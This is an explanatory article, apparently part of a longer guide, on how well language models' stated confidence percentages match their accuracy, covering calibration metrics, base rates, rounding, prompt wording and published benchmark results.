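The model is right on 969 reports. If it writes 97% next to every answer, its ECE is only about 0.1 points. But only 18 of its 47 YES answers are right, so when the inspector reads "YES, 97%", the chance of an incident is 38%.

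The cause is that incidents are rare. Before the model answers, the odds of an incident are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The model answers YES to 90% of incidents and 3% of other reports, so a YES is 30 times as likely for an incident. This raises the odds to 30 to 49, which is a 38% chance. The ratio would have to be 49 for half of the YES answers to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, shows that when 1% of cases are positive, a tool would have to flag positive cases at 99 times the rate of negative ones for half of its flags to be right.

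An accuracy figure from a balanced test can't be carried over to a real set of records, where eligible ones may be much rarer. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, ran into this problem when they used models to pick out studies for medical reviews. On a test set of 800 records, about a third of them eligible, 92.5% of the studies that Claude Sonnet 3.5 selected were eligible. On the full set of 119,695 records, only 9.6% were. The model still correctly rejected 98% of ineligible records, but there were so many of them that the 2% it wrongly selected outnumbered the eligible ones.

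#### Scoring P(YES) instead

Converting every reply to P(YES) reveals the problem. The 47 YES answers get a P(YES) of 97%, but only 38% of those reports describe an incident, a gap of 59 points. The 953 NO answers get 3%, and 0.2% of those reports describe an incident. The ECE rises from 0.1 to 5.4 points, and the P(YES) values add up to 74 predicted incidents, compared with 20 actual ones. Even an ECE of 5.4 points understates the error in the YES answers, because 95% of the answers are NO. The inspector should therefore check the accuracy of YES and NO answers separately, whatever the overall ECE.

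The Brier score is about 0.030 whether it is calculated from the chance of being right or from P(YES), because switching to P(YES) flips both the probability and the outcome for NO answers, leaving the squared difference unchanged. The switch does change the obvious baseline for comparison. Assigning a P(YES) of 2% to all 1,000 reports without reading them would score 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020, which is better than the model's score.

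AUROC does depend on which values it compares, and papers don't always make clear which version they report. If it compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, it is 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence. If it compares the P(YES) of true incidents with that of other reports, it is 0.935, but this comes entirely from the YES and NO answers and not from the percentages.

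*Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) suggests AUROC for rare classes, because a few extra YES answers can greatly change other common measures. AUROC is steadier only because it does not depend on how rare YES is. It would still be 0.935 if half the reports described incidents and 97% of the YES answers were right.

#### Splitting by the model's answer

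Splitting the results by the true answer isn't a fair test of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model can show large gaps. Suppose a model answers "YES, 80%" to 100 reports and 80 of them are truly YES, which is perfect calibration. Its confidence is 20 points too low on those 80 reports, where it is always right, and 80 points too high on the other 20, where it is always wrong. Hu split results this way using token probabilities, and Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful content and 0.73 on harmless content. The split is still a good way to see which kind of error a model makes. Llama, for example, flagged 85% of the harmless items.

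Splitting by the model's own answer avoids this, and the inspector can split new reports the same way. A random 200 of the 1,000 reports would contain only about nine YES answers, so it is better to label all 47 YES answers and a random sample of the NO answers. Missed incidents are harder to measure, because 200 random NO answers would contain, on average, fewer than 0.5 missed incidents.

### When a model uses only a few percentages

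Models tend to give the same few confidence percentages. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (*Findings of ACL*, 2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight different percentages between 60% and 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

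The user therefore has few thresholds to choose from. In this test, when the least confident 23.6% of answers were sent to a person, the remaining answers were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to move to the next threshold and send 39.7%. With one fewer error, the lower threshold would have met the target, but the next threshold would still have raised the number of answers to check from about 205 to 345. A user with time to check 270 would have to choose some of the tied answers at random.

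Using only a few values can make it impossible for a model to state an accurate percentage. If a report has a 60% chance of being answered correctly and the model only ever writes 90% or more, (p − q)² is at least 0.09. This adds to the expected squared error of 0.24 that would remain even if the model wrote 60%. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. But having few values also makes calibration easier to measure. With eight values, each can be its own group, so there is no need to choose bins.

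#### How ties can change a ranking

Researchers often compare methods by the area under a curve that shows how accuracy rises as more of the least confident answers go to a person. With only a few confidence thresholds, the curve has only a few measured points, and researchers have to choose how to connect them.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers share the top confidence, and 85% of them are right. If a person checked 350 of the 700, the unchecked ones would still be about 85% accurate, because nothing distinguishes the 700 answers from each other. A step curve of accuracy among the unchecked answers shows this by staying at 85% until the end, where by convention it reaches 100% because a person has checked everything. A straight line to that end point would wrongly imply that the unchecked 350 are 92.5% accurate.

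Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé scored five methods both ways for Qwen3-32B, averaging over four sets of texts:

| Source of the confidence | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate over four runs | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence when asked for two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Mean stated confidence over four runs | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
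| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

When the curve is drawn without straight lines between its points, the agreement rate drops from first to last in the ranking. Four runs can produce only a few different agreement rates, so much of its curve consisted of straight lines. Token probabilities almost never tie, so their score stays the same. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agreement rate also fell from first to last, among four methods. Papers that use straight lines may therefore have overrated repeated sampling, and it helps to check which kind of curve a paper used before relying on its ranking.

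To get finer percentages, Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest using the token probabilities of the digits. If the model gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second digit is certain to be 5, the confidence becomes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92%. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct percentages from eight to 630. The user could then reach 98% accuracy by sending 28.1% of answers to a person instead of 39.7%. But across the four sets of texts, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the finer percentages gave more choice of threshold but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones any better.

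## Overconfidence in tests of language models

Early tests of stated confidence gave mixed results. Tian and colleagues (2023) reported fairly encouraging ones. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the agreement among ten sampled answers, which was used as a substitute for its token probabilities. But on questions that play on popular misconceptions, the stated confidence had an ECE of 35 points. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on eight kinds of question and reported worse results. Most percentages were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and accuracy was far lower. The average ECE fell from 52 points for GPT-3 to 18 for GPT-4, but even GPT-4's percentages had an AUROC of only 0.63. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6%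 of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 6.4 points, but the percentages could not be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Later tests still find that models prefer a few round numbers, but no longer find that models are consistently overconfident. The same model can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another, and some newer models tend to be underconfident.

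### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

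The averages over the eleven models differ a lot between the question sets:

| Question set | Task | Mean stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions | 92% | 82% |
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension, four options | 82% | 94% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles, five options | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer | 69% | 52% |
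| LifeEval | Guessing a person's lifespan | 61% | 53% |

These figures average 81% and 72% when weighted by the number of questions. Both averages are lower than the overall figures that Michael and colleagues give, but the gap between them is the same nine points.

BoolQ is the closest of the six to the inspector's task. Ten of the eleven models were overconfident on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 99%, but it was right 85% of the time, so its percentages were almost no help in spotting errors. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which had an average confidence of 83% and was right 86% of the time.

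Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on both of the easiest sets, SciQ and SAT-EN. The exception on both was Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models.

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models solved about 96% of the puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45% but still stated average confidences between 64% and 90%. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, stated 89% and was right 34% of the time. Only 86 puzzles remained after Michael and colleagues removed those that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable form, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A question's difficulty also depends on the model, since the same puzzles were easy for o3 and very hard for GPT-4o.

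Michael and colleagues could also read the token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. These were generally higher than the stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated. The comparison puts the token probabilities at a slight disadvantage, because the models reasoned in writing first, which pushes the token probability of the final answer close to 1.

### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

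Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to change the difficulty and little else. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability for any guess.

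When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the actual probability of a correct guess was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest versions, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect* and have known since the 1970s that people show it too. A noisy confidence signal is enough to produce it without vanity or wishful thinking, even in a model with perfect calibration.

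Suppose half of the inspector's reports are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. The model misclassifies a quarter of each kind. Three quarters of the reports it classifies as easy are easy, so its chance of being right on them is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55%, or 85%. On the reports it classifies as hard, its chance is 65%. If it gives a confidence of 85% for the first group and 65% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

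Now sort the same answers by how hard the reports really are:

| Reports | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 65 = 80% | −15 points |
| Hard | 55% | 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 85 = 70% | +15 points |

The model looks underconfident on the easy reports and overconfident on the hard ones, although nothing is wrong with its percentages. It can only partly distinguish easy reports from hard ones, so its percentages only partly reflect the difference.

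The choice of test questions can then make this model look overconfident overall. If 80% of the reports in a test are hard, the model will be right on 63% of them and state 72% confidence on average, so it will look nine points overconfident. If 80% are easy, it will look nine points underconfident. Tests of language models often use hard questions, because easy ones don't separate good models from mediocre ones. Michael and colleagues accept that hard questions partly explain their own nine-point gap.

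Noise about difficulty can't fully explain the LifeEval results, however, because the prompt specifies how close the guess has to be. Claude Haiku 3 seems to have made little use of this information. Its stated confidence averaged about 80%, and its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point by which the best achievable probability fell, as happens when stated confidence hardly changes. Overconfidence rose by 0.73 points for each point of difficulty across the six chat models, but by only 0.17 across the five reasoning models. The reasoning models also used finer percentages, with about 61% being multiples of 5, compared with 91% for the chat models.

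Some of the reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and could have been in their training data. Michael and colleagues checked the answers for memorized table values using Claude Sonnet 4, one of the eleven models in the test. It detected clear use of specific values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in fewer than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 itself. The two Claude models had ECEs of 4 and 6 points, while the chat models averaged 15. Memorized tables therefore probably don't explain most of the difference between reasoning and chat models, though a model's check of its own answers may be unreliable.

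### Forecasting questions

KalshiBench tests models on YES-or-NO questions about future events. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on such events. The events happened after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the outcomes. All five models were overconfident:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Share right | NO answers | Percentages below 50% |
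|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 228 | 117 |

When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

The last two columns show a problem with the paper's other results. The prompt asked for the probability of YES, so nearly every NO should have come with a percentage below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered NO 231 times but wrote a percentage below 50% only once, so it was probably giving its confidence in its own answer. Nel's ECE figures treat every percentage as the probability of YES, so a reply of "NO, 95%" counts as near-certainty that the answer is YES. On that basis, GPT-5.2 had the worst ECE of the five models (0.395), and Claude Opus 4.5, which followed the instruction most closely, had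 the best (0.120).

Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 reasoned the longest and had the worst ECE. The mix-up doesn't affect the mean confidence in the table, which counts 5% for YES as 95% for NO. On this measure GPT-5.2 was 15 points overconfident, slightly less than Qwen3-235B, so the evidence that reasoning worsens calibration is weak. Claude Opus 4.5 is still the least overconfident, at about 5 points.

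Football forecasts gave a more favourable result. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and found no consistent bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence. But it averaged the probabilities from seven model versions before checking them, so overconfidence in one model could have offset underconfidence in another. The result therefore doesn't show that any single model was well calibrated. The models also rated their overall confidence separately, and these ratings helped rank forecasts by how likely they were to be correct. The outcome given the highest probability occurred in 49.8% of the forecasts with the lowest ratings and 73.1% of those with the highest.

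### Sorting documents and judging answers

A test by Circo (2026), in *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, looks much more like the inspector's work. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, read 500 short medical notes about injuries and chose the injured body part from a list of 26 codes. From Circo's figures, its mean stated confidence was about 85%, and it was right on about 87% of the notes. On the 239 notes where it stated more than 90%, its confidence averaged 97% and 98% of its answers were right. Its confidence was less reliable in the middle of the scale. Where it stated about 77%, it was right 64% of the time, though on only 50 notes.

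The token probabilities were less well calibrated than the stated confidence. They were above 90% for 434 of the 500 notes, averaging 99%, but only 92% of those answers were right. Over all the notes, the ECE comes to about 9 points for token probabilities and 4 for stated confidence. This is one small test of one model, and the notes were fairly easy for it, but it shows that stated confidence is not always inflated.

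Stated probabilities also did better in a test where a model judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared methods on 490 pairs of replies. In one, the model wrote the probability that reply A was better. In another, Landesberg read the token probabilities of "A" and "B". Each method's probabilities were then sorted into five bins:

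| Bin | Stated probability that A is better | How often A was better | Token probability of A | How often A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average error over the five bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average counts every bin equally, whereas ECE weights each bin by the number of pairs it holds. Weighting by size would probably raise the error for token probabilities, because most of them fell in the two end bins, where their errors were 0.29 and 0.37. The stated probabilities also had large errors in places. When the model put A's chance at about 69%, A was better less than half the time.

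Landesberg also asked the judge model to give a range around each quality score that should contain the true score 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 74% of the time, which is another form of overconfidence.

Harder judging tasks produce much larger calibration errors. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong in each pair. ECE ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B, which was right 77% of the time, to 74 points for Mistral Nemo, which was right 20%. Less accurate models mostly had higher ECE, as the hard-easy effect predicts.

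Six of the 14 models were right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model that is right 20% of the time will look 30 points overconfident even if it gives 50% confidence, the equivalent of guessing, on every question. The test is therefore partly responsible for the weakest models' calibration error. But difficulty doesn't explain all of the error. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were right almost equally often, 64% and 63% of the time, yet their ECEs were 18 and 26 points.

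Very small models can give probabilities that are less accurate than answering 50% every time. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had eight open-weight models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters rate the chance that an answer was correct, on tasks ranging from mathematics to summarizing and writing code. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.414, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. People who run a small model on their own computer should be especially careful with its percentages.

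### Models from 2026

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from early 2026. Its 200 multiple-choice questions were written for the test and kept private so that they couldn't end up in training data. A quarter of the questions are about facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The others involve spatial puzzles, exact calculations, or recalling a single word from a well-known text.

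Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random and honestly wrote 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. The main results were:

| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One person with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
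| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing because they were too sure of their wrong answers, although they were at least as accurate as a random guesser.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, it would have been calibrated on average and scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, which is better, so its percentages did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its answers over the whole range of percentages, and its accuracy rose steadily with them. It was underconfident on all four types of question, although the usual complaint is that language models are overconfident.

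Within each family of models, the larger ones had better scores, partly because they got more answers right, which also improves the Brier score. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, and nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%. ConfidenceBench predates models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and the Flash-Lite result is a good reason not to assume they are better calibrated.

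A later experiment found extreme overconfidence on much harder problems. In August 2026, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was flawed. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 62%, or about 54 expected solutions, but it solved only nine (10%).

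Solving even nine open problems is impressive, and the model's percentages still helped predict which ones it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the problems given the highest percentages, but shouldn't expect the model to solve most of them.

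How the model chose problems probably widened the gap. Its estimates were noisy, and it kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, so problems it overrated were more likely to get onto the list than problems it underrated. A careful forecaster would lower the estimates to allow for this. The task also differs from answering YES or NO, because the model had to predict whether days of future work would succeed.

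### Does training make models overconfident?

Many researchers suspect that companies' training methods make chat models overconfident. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two replies they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

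Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), attribute overconfidence to reward models that score confident answers higher. Suppose a reward model gives a reply 0.1 extra points for every ten percentage points of stated confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The language model gets the highest score by writing 100% every time. A reward based on the Brier score would remove this incentive.

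The explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence for it concerns token probabilities rather than the percentages that models write. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to follow instructions pushes their token probabilities towards uniformly high values. Neither finding shows that such training raises written percentages, and the 2023 study recommended using those percentages because their calibration often suffered less. Michael and colleagues and Nel both suggest that people's liking for confident replies is a cause of overconfidence, but neither tested it.

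Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people write about confidence. This simpler explanation would also account for the high, round numbers, without involving a reward model.

The BoolQ results show that question difficulty alone doesn't explain overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 answered the same questions and were right 85% and 86% of the time, so the questions were about equally hard for them. Yet Gemini's average stated confidence was 99%, while o3's was 83%. The difference must come from the models themselves, probably from their training, though these results don't show that the reward model in particular is the cause.

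But a general push towards confidence doesn't fully explain the results either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was 14 points overconfident on BoolQ and 6 points underconfident on the reading-comprehension questions after the same training. The two explanations are compatible. Training may set the general level of a model's percentages, while too little adjustment for difficulty makes them too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A direct test would be to ask a model for written percentages on the same questions before and after RLHF. If reward models cause the overconfidence, the percentages should rise by more than any gain in accuracy, on easy questions as well as hard ones.

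Gemini's two results matter more to the inspector than their cause. Subtracting the 14 points from every percentage would have made the reading-comprehension figures 20 points too low. The inspector has to get the size and even the direction of the correction from labelled reports of the same kind.

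## How the wording, the scale and the format change the percentage

Suppose the inspector's model answers YES to a report and writes 85%. The inspector then replaces "probability" with "certainty" in the prompt, and the model answers YES with 70%. The report and the answer are the same, so the chance that YES is right is the same too. At most one of the two percentages is correct, and the difference between them comes from the wording of the prompt.

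New wording does little harm if it lowers every percentage by the same amount, because the reports stay in the same order. It is more serious if the new wording changes some percentages and not others, because it then affects which reports the inspector checks.

### Rewording the request

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had nine models answer factual questions, then used seven prompts to ask how confident the models were in each answer. The prompts varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%), the key word (probability, certainty or confidence), and whether the reply was a number or a phrase such as "Almost certain". In an extreme case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer, about a children's television series, ranged from 5% to 95%. The mean was 70%, so apart from the prompt that produced 5%, the others must have averaged about 81%.

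Stated confidence varied more with the prompt than the other four kinds of confidence estimate in the study. The comparison was a little unfair because, for stated confidence, Xia and colleagues reworded the request for the number itself and even changed its scale. For the other methods, they made milder changes to the instruction to answer the question.

Smaller changes affect stated confidence less. *Look It Up* (2025) compared "rate your confidence in the answer" with a request to accompany the answer with a confidence score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Mostly the same answers got high scores under both wordings, but correlation doesn't measure whether one wording gave lower scores throughout.

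In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 99 trivia answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and asked again for the confidence in each answer, once with a paraphrased prompt and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If the inspector checks every report below 80%, a change of that size would add or remove 40 to 90 checks per 1,000 reports. Some of Claude's change may be random because its calls used the default temperature, but DeepSeek, which ran at temperature zero, had the largest change.

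Remarks unrelated to the question can also change the percentage. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put criticism or approval before the question. These cues raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities.

### The scale

Models write a few round numbers far more often than others. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether a different scale would change this. Six models answered about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

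That 79% may be too low. Gemini got only 75% of the school mathematics problems right and GPT-5.2 got 78%, although the much older GPT-4 solved more than 90% of such problems in 2023. If the marking counted some right answers as wrong, Gemini was less overconfident than it appears. Meyer and colleagues found this problem with their own trivia questions, and Claude's accuracy rose from 88% to 92% when they checked the apparent errors by hand.

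To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They set a cut-off near the top of the scale and found what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers were above it. They converted each share to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracted the position for wrong answers from the position for right ones. If confidence is unrelated to being right, the shares are equal and meta-d′ is 0. If 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, the positions are +0.92 and −0.92, and meta-d′ is 1.84. The measure is meant to stay the same when a model gives higher numbers for every answer.

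GPT-5.2 scored 1.84 on the 0-to-100 scale and 1.92 on a 0-to-20 scale. A score of 1.92 is equivalent to having 83% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones above the cut-off. The gain is small, but every model did better on the shorter scale. Calibration also improved, with GPT-5.2's ECE falling from 8 points to 5 and Gemini's from 15 to 11.

Even shorter scales did worse, and 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. The cut-off may exaggerate this, because Dai and Wang counted a reply as confident only if it was more than 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. On scales ending at 5 or 10, only the top number qualifies, so a 6 and a 9 out of 10 count the same.

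The experiments also included unusual ranges, to test whether models adapt to the limits or just write familiar numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, although only a fifth of the available numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's replies fell clearly outside the range. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top of the scale made the separation slightly worse for every model. Models evidently still choose some numbers because they are familiar, even when the range is unusual.

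Raising the bottom of the scale didn't help either. When 60 meant "no confidence at all" and 100 meant certainty, models still wrote numbers near the top, and the separation got worse for all six. This may be a concern for the prompt suggested earlier, which asks the inspector's model for a probability from 50% to 100%. But in that prompt 80% still means an 80% chance, while on Dai and Wang's scale 80 was halfway between no confidence and certainty. The inspector will therefore correctly understand a model that writes percentages in the usual way. It would still be sensible to compare this range with the full 0% to 100% on some labelled reports.

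Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them makes extreme percentages less common. Jhang asked models either for one probability or for five with weights, which were then averaged. In all 15 set-ups, the share of estimates at the ends of the scale was lower with averaging, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Some of this is arithmetic, since an average reaches 100% only if all five estimates do. The averaged estimates also usually changed less in response to new evidence, by up to 14 points, so a less extreme number isn't necessarily a better one.

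### Whose answer it is

A chat model receives a conversation as text that marks each message as the user's or its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, changed only that marking. They gave six open-weight models a four-option question with one option presented as the answer, and asked each model how confident it was in that answer. The answer appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply.

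On average, models stated percentages 18 points higher when the answer was presented as their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. The researchers had supplied every answer, so the difference can't be due to models choosing the answers they were most confident in.

The proposed remedy is to quote the model's answer back to it as if the user had suggested it, and then ask for the percentage. This lowered the ECE of the stated percentages by 18 points in the experiment. But the experiment used each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. GPT-5 nano's percentages in Circo's test were already close to its accuracy, so taking 18 points off them would have made them much worse. The remedy is worth trying on a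 model that has proved overconfident on labelled reports, though it needs a second prompt for every report.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which have also learned to follow requests and hold conversations. Averaged over the six pairs, the ECE of written percentages was 39 points for the base models and 55 for the instruction-tuned ones. It rose to 61 when the instruction-tuned models received the question in chat format. Only a quarter of the options were right, so a model that wrote 86% next to every option would get an ECE of 61.

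This experiment is close to the direct test that the debate about overconfidence has lacked, and it suggests that training after the base stage raises written percentages. It doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, because instruction tuning usually combines imitation of good replies with learning from human preferences, and the experiment didn't separate the two.

Models also give their own answers higher percentages when the prompt doesn't identify their source. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), a model's own wrong answer received 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The model may simply agree with its own answer, since whatever led it to write that answer will probably also lead it to rate the answer highly.

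### Number first, answer first, or a second prompt

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a percentage written before the answer, which estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, from one written after it, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right.

With YES and NO, the order of the answer and the percentage matters most when random sampling picks the less likely answer. Suppose the model gives YES a 75% chance and writes "75%" first. It will then write NO in about a quarter of replies. The inspector reads "75%, NO" and records a P(YES) of 25%, the reverse of the model's estimate. If the NO comes first, the model can take it into account when it writes the number.

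Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for their confidence before and after they answered. The later numbers were usually better, though mostly by a modest amount. The biggest gain was on mathematics, where the AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and their ECE fell from 29 points to 21. On logic questions, however, the same two models' earlier numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the fuller internal signal of confidence appears only after the model has written its answer, which may explain the general pattern.

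The number can come straight after the answer or in reply to a separate prompt. Meyer and colleagues compared the two:

| Model | How the number was requested | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | With the answer | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | In a second prompt | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| DeepSeek Flash | With the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | In a second prompt | 0.920 | 0.132 |

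The differences in AUROC mean little, because Claude got only eight questions wrong and DeepSeek nine. DeepSeek's worse Brier score is more informative. Its confidence in the second prompt averaged 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. These results don't suggest that a separate prompt is worth the extra cost.

#### Whether the request changes the verdict

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed the same when they removed the request for a confidence number, and accuracy in Dai and Wang's test was also stable across scales. Individual verdicts may still have changed, because accuracy would be the same if the request turned 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones.

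The inspector can check this by running 100 reports with and without the request and counting the verdicts that differ. Some will differ by chance, so the inspector should also run one of the prompts twice on the same reports and use the number of verdicts that differ between those two runs as the baseline.

### Where the token probability is read

How researchers ask a question also affects token probabilities, and therefore claims that one kind of confidence is better than the other. Kim and Kang had five open-weight models answer questions from four collections, giving 20 combinations of model and collection. Each model wrote its answer and a stated confidence in one reply. They kept both fixed and calculated the token probability of that same answer in different contexts, including after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced it.

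The average token probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the full prompt. A likely explanation is that a model asked a bare question often replies in a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an improbable way to begin. The order of the answers changed too:

| Measure of confidence | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
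| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.757 |

From the same answers, a researcher would conclude that stated confidence is better if they used the bare question, but worse if they used the full prompt. This reversal was statistically clear in both directions in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Even switching between two prompts that didn't ask for confidence could change which method did better.

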